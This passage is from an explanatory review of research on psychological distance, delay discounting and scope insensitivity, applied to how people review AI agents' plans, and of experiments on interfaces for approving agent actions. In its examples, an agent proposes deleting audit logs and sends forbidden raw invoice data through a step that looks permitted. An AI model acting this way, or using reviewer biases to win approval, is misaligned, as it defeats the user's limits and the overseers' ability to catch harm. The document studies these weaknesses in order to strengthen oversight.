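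One well-powered replication tested a related prediction about forming impressions. People who read a list of someone's traits form a much better impression if the list includes "warm" than if it includes "cold". McCarthy and Skowronski (2011) found that this word mattered more when the person described was distant in time, having attended the readers' university ten years earlier, than when the person was a current student. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy et al., 2018) repeated the experiment at eight sites with 1,069 people. The effect was *d* = 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 in the original study.

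McCarthy said he could not remember whether he had stopped collecting data for the original study because the result had become significant. When the team combined the old and new results, the average effect was 0.13, just distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the effect is probably real but small. An effect of that size would seldom change a reviewer's verdict on step 14, though it could change some close decisions.

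### Moral verdicts

Moral principles are general, whereas excuses usually depend on the details of a case. Eyal, Liberman and Trope therefore predicted in 2008 that people would judge distant wrongdoing more harshly, because they would think of the principle and forget the excuse. In one of their scenarios, a woman uses an old national flag to clean her house. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* describes an experiment in which people tended to call such an act "desecrating a national symbol" rather than "cutting a flag into rags" when it was distant in time. The same reasoning applies to good deeds. If a fashion company gives to the poor and its sales rise as a result, people should find the gift more virtuous from a distance, because they think less about the sales.

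The 2008 experiments supported the prediction. In 2012 Han Gong and Douglas Medin tested it another way. They asked 34 people a chain of questions about either why or how they would stay healthy, meant to put them in an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, and then had them judge similar scenarios. The concrete group judged more harshly, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Gong and Medin also repeated one of the 2008 experiments with 36 Americans, who judged wrongs that would happen tomorrow more harshly than wrongs a year away.

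Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to settle the matter at Belgrade University. They registered their plan beforehand, chose samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the original effects, and then combined their data with data from the earlier laboratories. In the table, a positive effect size means that distance or abstract thinking made verdicts more extreme, as the theory predicts.

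| What varied | What people judged | Belgrade sample | Effect in Belgrade, *g* | Effect in all laboratories, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow or next year | Wrongdoing | 116 | −0.06 | −0.07 (210 people) |
| Own or another person's viewpoint | Wrongdoing | 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 (145 people) |
| Tomorrow or next year | Good deeds | 84 | −0.26 | 0.06 (131 people) |
| Questions about how or why | Wrongdoing | 48 | −0.68 | −0.34 (163 people) |

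Distance in time had no reliable effect, social distance had the predicted effect, and abstract thinking had the opposite effect. The social distance result supports the theory less clearly than it seems to, because people in the distant group judged the acts from the viewpoint of a particular person they knew. If they believed that other people are more easily shocked than they are, they would give harsher answers without picturing the acts more abstractly.

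The two sides explained the results differently. Gong and Medin argue in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that the effect of "how" and "why" questions is robust, since three research groups in three countries had now found it. They add that distance in time may work differently from abstract thinking, and that none of the experiments on time had checked whether it made people think abstractly. In a reply published alongside theirs, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggest that asking why someone did wrong leads people to look for an explanation, which brings excuses to mind. When they tested this on 83 students, those who considered why the act happened thought more about its circumstances than those who considered how. The first group also judged the act somewhat less harshly, but this difference was not statistically significant.

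The explanation is plausible, but the theorists offered it after the prediction had failed. It also makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because "why" questions are one of the standard ways to make people think abstractly. In the same exchange, Žeželj and Jokić tested the explanation on good deeds with 107 students. "Why" questions made the deeds seem slightly less virtuous, as expected, but again the difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in what people said they had thought about.

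*Construal level and free will beliefs* narrows the prediction, reporting that abstract thinking made moral verdicts more extreme only when the wrongdoer was thinking more about a distant aim than about the immediate act. This might reconcile some of the conflicting findings, since different scenarios make different intentions prominent.

A reviewer could see step 6 as destroying records that auditors are entitled to ask for, which sounds like a matter of principle. The 2008 prediction implies that this reviewer would object more strongly the further away the audit was, but the pooled results for time give little reason to expect either this or the opposite. The results for "why" questions suggest a practical risk. A reviewer who asks why the agent wants to delete the logs may be told that deletion is the cheapest way to meet the savings target, and may then find it easier to excuse.

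### The average effect and the missing link

Soderberg and colleagues also pooled 179 studies of the downstream effect of distance on judgements and choices. The average effect was *g* = 0.526, with an interval from 0.471 to 0.582. The trim and fill correction for unpublished studies added 59 hypothetical studies and lowered the average to 0.383. The effects of time, space and social distance were similar in size. Only four studies examined likelihood, too few for a separate estimate. As with the direct effect, online studies found weaker effects than laboratory studies.

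These averages are hard to reconcile with the multilab study, in which next year differed from tomorrow by only 0.08 standard deviations on the BIF. In a simple version of the theory, where abstraction affects judgement in a straight line:

*effect of distance on judgement through abstraction* = *effect of distance on abstraction* × *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between abstraction and judgement among people at the same distance. Suppose it is 0.5, which would be strong for social psychology. An effect of 0.08 on abstraction then produces an effect of 0.04 on judgement. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the effect on judgement through abstraction cannot exceed 0.08. Even the older estimate of the direct effect, 0.475, is too small to fully explain a downstream effect of 0.526. Imprecise measurement makes the effect on abstraction look smaller than it is, but the BIF would have to be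 almost pure noise for the true effect to be large enough to close the gap.

There are three main ways out, and more than one may be right:

- **The downstream effects are exaggerated.** McCarthy's result, the null results for time and moral judgement, and the audit in which 19 of 20 replications failed all favor this explanation.
- **Distance affects judgement without changing abstraction.** People may feel less about distant events, be impatient, or assume that something will turn up before the date arrives.
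- **The BIF measures the wrong kind of abstraction.** Distance might change which features of a plan people notice while hardly affecting whether they describe locking a door as "securing the house".

If the first explanation is right, the date of the audit matters little in itself. If the second is right, the date may matter a good deal, but describing step 6 more concretely might not help, because vague thinking was not the cause. Only the third leaves the original theory mostly intact, and its defenders would then need a measure that predicts verdicts better than the BIF does. The first explanation has the most direct evidence, although McCarthy's combined estimate and the result for social distance suggest that some effects are not zero.

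### Distance does not simply mean neglect

Trope and Liberman predict that as an option becomes more distant, its value moves towards the value of its abstract description, which can be better or worse than its details. This differs from the common reading that distant harms count for less. In Trope and Liberman's examples, handing a dollar to a homeless stranger on the subway late at night becomes more attractive from a distance because people think of it as "helping another person", while peeking at a neighbor's exam becomes less attractive because they think of it as "cheating".

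A weighted average shows how this works. Trope and Liberman do not give a formula, and all the numbers below are invented. Let *H* be the value of the abstract description, *L* the value of the details, and *w* the weight on the abstract description, which rises with distance:

*value* = *w* × *H* + (1 − *w*) × *L*

Suppose *w* is 0.5 for a plan that starts tomorrow and 0.7 for one that starts next year. One reviewer pictures step 6 abstractly as saving money (+6) and treats the audit as a detail (−4), so the step's value rises from 1 to 3 with distance. Another pictures it abstractly as destroying evidence (−6) and treats the saving as a detail (+4), so its value falls from −1 to −3. Both reviewers have the same facts and their weights shift by the same amount, but distance makes the first more willing to approve the step and the second less willing.

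This flexibility is also a weakness, because a supporter of the theory can explain either verdict after the fact by deciding which feature was central. To test the theory on plan review, researchers would have to record what people think step 6 is mainly about before changing the dates. The films experiment came close, because the researchers set the goal before anybody chose.

Trope and Liberman also suggest why the habit of thinking abstractly about the future might mislead people. It makes sense to start with the general idea, because details usually become clearer as an event approaches and people can often put off a decision until then. But Trope and Liberman argue that people keep the habit when they make decisions they cannot revisit. Approving a long plan may be such a decision, because the agent could carry out a step, such as deleting logs, before the reviewer has considered its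 details.

Climate change tests the theory outside the laboratory, since its worst effects are delayed and spread over many people. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain for *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012). People who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected it to hit distant developing countries hard were also more prepared to reduce their own energy use. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed polls and other studies and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening here and now. They found mixed evidence on whether seeing it as distant discourages action.

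Surveys like these cannot show what causes what. Worry about the climate may make people notice its effects nearby, rather than the reverse. Still, the finding on developing countries is evidence against the idea that a harm must feel close before anyone will act. A reviewer could similarly take the 50,000 users in step 14 seriously without knowing any of them.

### Deciding on behalf of others

Reviewers usually decide for an employer, its customers or both. The theory treats other people as distant, so it predicts that people focus more on desirability and less on feasibility when they choose for somebody else. *Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes this about advice, and *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports the effect in four studies of how people predict others' preferences and choose for them.

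The clearest numbers come from medicine. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) asked 404 first-year medical students in China to choose between two cancer treatments, either for themselves or as a doctor advising a patient. Of every 100 patients who had surgery, 50 survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiation therapy, but only 20 were alive after five years. Students answered on a scale from 1 (confidently choosing radiation) to 6 (confidently choosing surgery).

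When the description mentioned only survivors, students choosing for themselves averaged 2.64 and students advising a patient averaged 3.41, a difference of about half a standard deviation. When it mentioned both survivors and deaths, the averages were 2.56 and 3.03. When it mentioned only deaths, they were 2.28 and 2.16, and the difference was not significant. So students gave more weight to the five-year result when they advised someone else, but not under every wording. The paper's abstract and results section differ on whether the wording significantly changed the effect of advising, so the pattern needs replication.

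If the pattern carried over to plan review, a person approving step 6 for a company might give more attention to the audit in month 8 than a person spending their own money. Psychological distance could explain the pattern, but so could a doctor's professional duties, or the fact that the doctor doesn't personally risk dying on the operating table. The experiment does not separate these explanations. A reviewer likewise has professional duties and rarely pays for the loss.

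### Concrete plans from a non-human author

Most of the experiments gave people a brief description of an activity and let them fill in the rest. An agent's plan already contains 18 steps, so much of what the reviewer pictures is concrete from the start. That might cancel some of the effect of distance, because somebody reading about file types, disk speeds and retention periods is less likely to think only of "saving money".

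A step-by-step plan is concrete mainly about means. It may specify exactly which logs the agent will delete but leave out who might need them. The reviewer then has a detailed picture of the deletion but only a vague one of an audit that would need those logs. The theory's single scale from concrete to abstract does not capture this well, because the same person can think concretely about an action and abstractly about its consequences.

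People may also judge a plan differently depending on whether an AI or a person wrote it. Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, argue that people picture an AI system's actions in terms of how it does them, not why, because they do not think of it as having goals or intentions of its own. They tested how this affects persuasion in several studies with 1,668 people in total. Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* describes one study, in which people looked at a website encouraging sunscreen use. Concrete arguments were more persuasive than abstract ones when the website featured an artificial doctor, but the type of argument made no difference when it featured a human doctor.

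On this account, a reviewer might look closely at how an agent will shorten log retention without asking whether the company should shorten it. An agent's concrete reasons might also be more convincing than they should be. A reviewer might approve the change more readily if told "This frees 40 terabytes" than if told it is sensible record-keeping, although neither reason addresses the audit. These are guesses from studies in which people received advice about their own behavior and had no plan to approve.

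The effect may also depend on how the system presents itself. The University of Technology Sydney, where Kim works, reports that an AI with a human name or human-like features was better at persuading people on questions of "why", but people were less likely to accept unfair offers from it. Current agents often have human names, talk in ordinary language and explain what they are trying to achieve, so reviewers may see them as having purposes more readily than people did with the artificial doctor in 2020. If so, reviewers would ask "why" more often, and the agent that wrote the plan would answer.

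## Delay discounting and insensitivity to scale

A reviewer can misjudge late or widespread effects even without thinking about them abstractly. People tend to give a consequence less weight the later it comes (delay discounting), and they often judge a harm almost the same whether it affects few people or many (scope insensitivity). Both ideas are older than construal level theory, and neither depends on it. Discounting could lead a reviewer to approve step 6 of the storage plan by mistake, and scope insensitivity could do the same for step 14.

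### Two formulas for delay

Economists usually assume that a consequence loses the same percentage of its value with every month of delay, which is exponential discounting. If *A* is the amount, *t* the delay in months and *r* the monthly rate, its value today is:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

With *r* at 0.05, $100 is worth $95.24 today if it arrives in a month and $55.68 if it arrives in a year.

In experiments, people's choices often follow a different curve. *Social discounting of pain* gives the hyperbolic formula, which describes choices between delayed rewards well in humans and a range of other species:

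*V* = *A* / (1 + *kt*)

Here *k* measures how steeply a person discounts. With *k* at 0.05 a month, $100 in a month is again worth $95.24, but $100 in a year is worth $62.50. The first month of waiting removes 4.8% of the value, while the thirteenth removes only 3% of what is left, so the same delay reduces value by a larger percentage when it starts now than when it starts later.

This difference allows a hyperbolic discounter to change their mind just because time has passed, which economists call a preference reversal. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* describes a person who prefers $500 now to $550 in 12 months, but also prefers $550 in two years to $500 in 12 months. Both choices offer 10% more money for waiting another 12 months, so an exponential discounter would answer both the same way. The person in the example would plan to wait for the $550 and then, a year later,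 take the $500.

### Step 6 with and without discounting

Suppose the company goes back to its old retention period after the audit, so that step 6 saves $9,000 at the end of each of eight months, or $72,000 in total. The expected loss is 20% of $400,000, or $80,000. A reviewer who doesn't discount should reject the step.

A reviewer who discounts hyperbolically, with *k* at 0.05 a month, divides the first month's saving by 1.05, the second by 1.10, and so on up to 1.40 for the eighth. The savings are then worth about $59,300. The expected loss all falls in month 8, so the reviewer divides it by 1.40 and gets about $57,100. That is less than the savings, so the step now looks worth approving.

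| How the reviewer discounts | Savings | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $72,000 | $80,000 | Reject |
| Exponentially, 10% a year | $69,500 | $75,100 | Reject |
| Hyperbolically, *k* = 0.05 a month | $59,300 | $57,100 | Approve |
| Hyperbolically, *k* = 0.05 a month, and the whole plan starts a year later | $39,600 | $40,000 | Reject |

Discounting reduces the loss more than the savings because the loss comes all at once at the end, while some of the savings come early. Any *k* above about 0.035 a month changes the verdict. Postponing the whole plan by a year barely changes it back, because the months between the first saving and the audit matter less when they are all far away. So the same reviewer, with the same facts, might approve step 6 if the agent starts tomorrow and reject it if the agent starts next year.

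### When discounting is reasonable

A company can reasonably prefer early money, which it can invest or use to repay debt. But at an ordinary business discount rate of 10% a year, the reviewer should still reject step 6. The savings outweigh the loss only if the company discounts later money at more than about 3% a month, which compounds to 42% a year. A firm about to run out of cash might use a rate that high.

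High inflation is another good reason to prefer immediate money, since later money buys less. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* found much steeper discounting of gains in countries with extreme inflation, and its authors consider this preference rational in such conditions.

Uncertainty about the audit is a poor reason to take more off after multiplying $400,000 by 20%, because the 20% already allows for the chance that the audit never happens. A reviewer who ignores the audit because they expect to have changed jobs by month 8 is not helping the company either. A preference reversal is also a sign of error unless the company's situation has changed, because the two verdicts cannot both be right.

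### How steeply people discount

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* covers 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans first chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between similar shares of a typical local income. Those who took the immediate money then got better offers for waiting, up to the equivalent of $750. Further questions covered payments and larger sums. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient), national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But country of residence explained at most 20% of the variation in scores, so two reviewers in the same office may well differ more than the average reviewers from two countries.

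The money was hypothetical, though the researchers cite other research in which hypothetical and real choices gave similar results. They excluded almost half of the original 25,877 responses, mostly because people had failed an attention check, answered too fast or not finished.

The *k* of 0.05 in the step 6 calculation is not extreme. In one experiment in *Impact of construal level manipulations on delay discounting* (Yi, Stuppy-Sullivan and colleagues, 2017), American students chose between hypothetical sums of up to $100, and their typical values convert to between 0.10 and 0.18 a month. However, some people are more patient when the sums are larger. Someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year may prefer to wait a year for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now. Estimates from choices of up to $100 may therefore exaggerate how steeply a reviewer would discount an expected loss of $80,000.

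Other researchers use a third formula, which treats "now" as special and discounts everything later at a steady rate:

*V* = *β* × *δ*ᵗ × *A*, for any delay longer than zero

The *δ* is an ordinary monthly discount factor. The *β* is a one-off penalty on any reward that is not immediate, and a *β* of 1 means no penalty. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated a *β* of 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for other rewards. So people took about 6% off the value of money because it was not immediate, and about 25% off the value of other rewards.

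This penalty cannot change the verdict on step 6, because even the first saving is a month away and *β* reduces the savings and the loss by the same percentage. But it could affect how carefully the reviewer reads the plan. Checking 18 steps takes effort now, while the benefit of avoiding a bad audit comes in eight months. Cheung and colleagues found that present bias was stronger for effort than for money, although weaker than for rewards such as consumption. Nobody appears to have measured this bias in people reviewing agents' plans, but it would lead reviewers to skim plans even if they would weigh the audit properly once they noticed it.

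### Losses and dread

Most of these estimates come from gains, but the late consequence in step 6 is a loss. People generally discount losses less than gains, a pattern called the sign effect. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* cites an early estimate by the economist Richard Thaler that people discount gains at three to ten times the rate for losses. In the 61-country study, about 40% of participants showed the effect, making it the most common anomaly. They would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year.

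In *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024) asked about 7,000 people online to make 17 choices each between sums today and sums in three months. One group chose between gains and another between losses. A third group faced choices such as paying $25 today, or receiving $25 today and paying $100 in three months. The second option, like step 6, offers money now and a bill later.

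People made the patient choice an average of 10.3 times out of 17 for gains, 13.7 times for losses, and 13.5 times for a gain followed by a loss. The average for gains corresponds to valuing $100 in three months at about $74 today, and the average for losses to treating a $100 bill due in three months as about as bad as paying $91 today. These figures give a *k* in the hyperbolic formula of roughly 0.12 a month for gains and 0.03 for losses.

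These rates reverse the earlier conclusion about step 6. A reviewer who applied 0.12 to the savings and 0.03 to the audit would value the savings at about $48,300 and the expected loss at about $64,500, and would reject the step by a wider margin than someone who did not discount at all. The calculation applies averages from small, personal, three-month choices to a company's eight-month plan, so the exact figures mean little. But it shows that ordinary impatience doesn't necessarily make people approve plans with late losses. Reviewers are likely to make that error only if they discount the loss about as steeply as the savings.

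Mansell and colleagues also found that mixed choices were harder to follow. About 20% of people who faced a gain followed by a loss switched back and forth inconsistently, compared with 13% of those who faced only gains. Another 128 people in the mixed group apparently mistook losses for gains, so reviewers may approve some bad plans because they misread them rather than because they are impatient.

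Dread may explain why people discount future losses so little. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) describes a study by George Loewenstein in which people would pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than one in three days. People who wait a year for the shock also dread it for a year, and that dread can outweigh the discounting of the shock itself. The discount rate is then negative, so the harm counts for more the later it comes. Dawson and Johnson modeled this by adding up the unpleasant feelings over the whole wait. In British survey data, they found that people dreaded losses more than they savored equal gains.

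*The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* supports the link with emotion. Across six studies of 1,077 people, the gap between gains and losses was larger for future events than past ones, and differences in how people felt while thinking about the events explained this. A reviewer who would have to answer for a failed audit may well feel some of that dread, but one who only has to click "approve" may feel none.

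Some people prefer to get a loss over with, while others prefer to put it off. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral effects in time preference for losses*, found that the size of a loss affected these two groups differently, and that individuals' patterns were more diverse than the group results suggested. A company therefore cannot assume that all its reviewers make the same mistake with step 6.

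### Discounting for other people

People seem to be more patient on others' behalf than on their own. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, Ziegler and Tunney (2012) asked people to choose between sums such as $500 now and $1,000 next week, and to say what other people should choose. These others ranged from parents and siblings to cousins and strangers. The more distantly related the other person was, the less people discounted the later money.

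Ziegler and Tunney also discuss the idea that people discount their own future because they care about themselves in ten years about as much as they care about someone else close to them. On that view, personal impatience may be rational, but it is no reason for the reviewer to discount the company's money at the same rate.

Li and Chu (2024), in *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing*, found a similar difference among 75 students in China. Those choosing for themselves took the smaller, sooner sum 69% of the time, compared with 55% for those choosing for a stranger. Choosing for a stranger may have made students more patient, or it may have made them less careful, since answering at random would also bring the figure closer to 50%. More patience would help a reviewer give the audit its proper weight, but less care would make their verdict on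 every step less reliable.

### Abstract thinking and patience

Construal level theory predicts that people who think abstractly will care more about the amount of money in such choices and be more willing to wait, because the amount is the central feature and the delay is secondary. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, lists seven experiments by three teams on this idea. All seven found less discounting in people with an abstract frame of mind. But the results could also look this consistent if failed experiments went unpublished, and the review mentions a fourth team that tested the opposite hypothesis, that concrete thinking makes people patient.

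Yi and colleagues tried both approaches in three experiments, each with 42 to 47 students. Every student attended two sessions a week apart and answered questions before choosing between receiving money sooner or later.

- In the first experiment, students explained either why or how they would do things such as laundry. They discounted less after the "why" questions, but only if they had done the "how" session first.
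- In the second, students described concrete events, such as their lunch, either today or at the same future dates as the money. They discounted less after describing the future.
- In the third, all the questions were about "why", but they concerned either today or the future. Students discounted less after thinking about today, though only if they had done the future session first.

Yi and colleagues suggest that people normally picture the present concretely and the future abstractly, and that breaking either habit makes them more patient. This would fit all three results, but they proposed it partly in response to the odd effects of order, and one of their own findings goes against it. Among students describing the future, those who gave the most concrete answers discounted the most. The experiments had too few students to settle whether a reviewer should picture the audit in more detail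 or think more about the purpose of keeping logs.

Li and Chu varied temporal distance directly. In their first experiment, 80 students chose between lottery prizes, such as 450 yuan immediately or 600 yuan a month later. They chose the sooner prize 78% of the time when the lottery was on the same day and 53% of the time when it was 30 days away. Both construal level theory and the hyperbolic discounting formula predict this drop. Under the formula, anyone with a *k* between 0.33 and 0.5 a month would prefer 450 yuan today to 600 yuan in a month, but would prefer the 600 yuan if both dates were a month later. The experiment therefore cannot show that abstraction caused the change.

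Varying the likelihood of winning gives a better comparison, because it doesn't change the dates. In Li and Chu's second experiment, students chose the sooner prize 63% of the time when the chance of getting the money was 90%, and 61% when it was 10%. The theory predicts more patience at 10%, but the two rates were nearly the same. With only 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

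All of these experiments used gains. With a late loss such as the one in step 6, construal might counteract discounting if abstract thinking makes people concentrate on the size of the loss.

### Harm to many people

Delay plays no part in step 14. The difficulty is adding up the waiting time:

50,000 users × 20 seconds = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 278 hours a week

At $30 an hour, the lost time is worth about $8,300 a week, while the slower disks save $2,000. The reviewer should reject step 14 unless the users' time is worth less than $7.20 an hour. At $30 an hour, the step would be worth approving for a company with fewer than 12,000 users.

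The best-known evidence that people neglect such numbers is a survey from the early 1990s. Economists asked three groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The first group read that 2,000 birds were at risk, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average amount by 10%.

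Suppose a reviewer's sense of harm grew that slowly. The reviewer might correctly value the time 500 users would lose in step 14 at about $83 a week. For 50,000 users, the same reviewer would put the loss at about $92 and approve the step to save $2,000.

Critics of the bird survey give several reasons not to treat its results as an error. Someone who can spare only $80 for wildlife may offer all of it to save 2,000 birds and have nothing to add for 200,000. Each group saw only one number, so nobody said that 200,000 birds were worth about the same as 2,000. Few people know what a bird is worth or whether 20,000 is a lot, so respondents may have named a sum that seemed decent for a good cause.

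Many later surveys found that people would pay more to protect more. In *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, Chung (2025) showed people a presentation on video or in virtual reality, then asked what they would pay to protect either 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest. The amounts were sensitive to the area protected, and the video worked as well as the virtual reality. So people can be sensitive to scale even when each group sees only one number. But economists disagree about how large the difference between groups should be. If people valued every hectare equally, they would pay two and a half times as much for 50% as for 20%, but they may reasonably value the first hectares more.

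Such defences mostly fail for step 14. The reviewer is estimating a loss rather than making a donation, so their own budget doesn't matter. Each additional user loses the same 20 seconds, so the estimate should rise in proportion to the number of users. A reviewer could still argue that 20 seconds is too short to be worth anything, because people will glance at something else while they wait, or that the company doesn't pay for its customers' time. These arguments concern the value of each user's wait and don't justify giving the same answer for 500 users as for 50,000.

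### One victim or many

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, describe a related belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of unidentified ones. If that were true of reviewers, they might stop a step that harmed a single named customer but approve one that did far more harm to thousands of anonymous users.

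Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct the bias by teaching people about it. Those people gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. By analogy, warning reviewers about the bias might make them less concerned about the single customer without making them more concerned about the thousands.

But the effect has not held up well. FORRT's replication atlas entry for that article, *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one replication, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no identifiable victim effect. The upper limit of their interval was 0.3% of the variation in the results. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of studies in which pictures and details of a child changed people's emotions but mostly did not make them willing to donate more.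 In one study, identifying the victim reduced donations.

*The elusive power of the individual victim* compared charitable appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in their effectiveness. This is evidence against the idea that a single victim attracts more help, but it is still consistent with scope insensitivity, since people who responded to the number of victims would have given more to the many. Similarly, adding a photograph of one waiting user to step 14 would probably change few reviewers' verdicts, and reviewers might neglect the other 49,999 users with or without it.

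The studies of children in need suggest that people can use numbers if they start from one case. Asking participants how much they would give for one child before asking about the whole group raised their donations to the group. A reviewer who first decided that 20 seconds of one user's time was worth about 17 cents would at least have a figure to multiply by the number of users.

### Telling the explanations apart

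An experiment could separate discounting, scope insensitivity and construal by changing one feature of the storage plan at a time and showing each version to a different group of reviewers. The groups must be separate because a reviewer who saw both 500 and 50,000 users would notice what had changed, and real reviewers see only one plan. The reviewers should also be told that the finance department has already converted all sums to today's money, which removes the legitimate financial reason to discount.

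| What changes between groups | If reviewers discount delays | If reviewers are insensitive to scale | If distance acts through abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in month 8 or month 20, with the same savings | More approvals of step 6 for month 20 | No change | Depends on what reviewers think step 6 is for |
| Whole plan starts tomorrow or next year | No change if exponential; verdicts may reverse if hyperbolic | No change | Depends on what reviewers think step 6 is for |
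| 500 or 50,000 users | More rejections of step 14 for 50,000 | Almost no change | More rejections of step 14 for 50,000 |
| Same facts, with the purpose or the means emphasized | No change | No change | Verdicts shift |

Changing the start date of the whole plan is not a sufficient test of psychological distance by itself, because a hyperbolic discounter may also change their verdict, as the step 6 calculation showed. The researchers would also need to ask some reviewers beforehand what step 6 is mainly for, predict from their answers which way abstraction should shift their verdicts, and measure how abstractly people pictured the step. If approvals changed with the date but abstraction did not, discounting would be the better explanation.

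A separate set of money choices could measure how steeply each reviewer discounts gains and losses. If discounting causes bad approvals, moving the audit should most affect the reviewers who discount losses most steeply. This link would be hard to detect in a small sample, because laboratory measures of patience predict everyday behavior poorly. In Mansell and colleagues' data, the correlation between patience and the share of income people saved was 0.13 when patience was measured with choices between gains, and 0.03 when it was measured with choices between losses.

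## Experiments with people who review agents' plans and actions

The evidence on distance, delay and scale comes from studies in which people chose between lotteries, payments or descriptions of everyday actions. A few recent experiments have studied people checking the work of AI agents. Some compared ways of displaying an agent's request, and others gave people more or less control over the agent's plan. None varied how late a harm would arrive or how many people it would reach, so they can't show whether distance changes a reviewer's verdict. They do show how often reviewers make mistakes when the harm is immediate, and how much it helps to give them better information.

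### Showing the combined consequence

An action can look harmless and still complete something the user has forbidden. In one example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, and a few steps later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying and the original instruction.

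The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows. Half of them broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- **The plain prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- **The detailed prompt** added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
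- **The full log** added the user's original instruction and a list of all earlier events in order of time.
- **The consequence view** contained the same facts as the full log, but arranged them around what the action would do.

In the consequence view, the user's restriction appears word for word at the top. Below it, the file's history appears next to the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The interface highlights the events behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them to check it.

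| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking requests that reviewers approved, fell from 66 of 120 with the plain prompt to 29 of 120 with the consequence view. Reviewers rejected 37 more rule-breaking requests but only 7 more legitimate ones, so they did not simply become stricter about everything. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, since the full log had already reduced unsafe approvals to 39.

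It is much less certain whether the arrangement of the facts also helped. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and decision order, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence view lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They estimated that it lowered the approval rate for legitimate requests by 1.7 points, with an interval from a 10.9-point reduction to a 7.5-point increase. They had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

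The experiment was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 32.5% to 24.2%, researchers would need about 455 rule-breaking requests per interface, even if each person's answers were independent of one another. This study had 120 per interface, from 20 people. The evidence for faster decisions is a little stronger, since the interval for the difference in time just excludes zero. But reviewers took about twice as long with both the log and the consequence view as with the plain prompt, and found them more demanding.

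Rule-breaking requests would normally be much rarer than in the experiment, so reviewers would block more legitimate actions for each harmful one they stopped. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 break the rules and that reviewers behave as they did in the study. Reviewers using the consequence view would stop about three more harmful actions than those using the plain prompt, but would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions would leak customer data, but not if they would only misfile a calendar entry. Reviewers might also get used to approving everything when violations are rare, and so miss more harmful actions.

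The consequence view did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests (about 23%) with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. However, reviewers using the log already did better on these requests than on the rest, so they had less room to improve. Thirty decisions per interface are too few to tell which explanation is right.

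The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequence, so the experiment does not show whether people would catch a wrong one. The researchers separately tested the software behind the statements. It recognized 107 of 120 rule-breaking situations, missed seven, and reported in the other six that it did not have enough evidence. It did slightly worse when the violation depended on earlier steps, recognizing 69 of 80.

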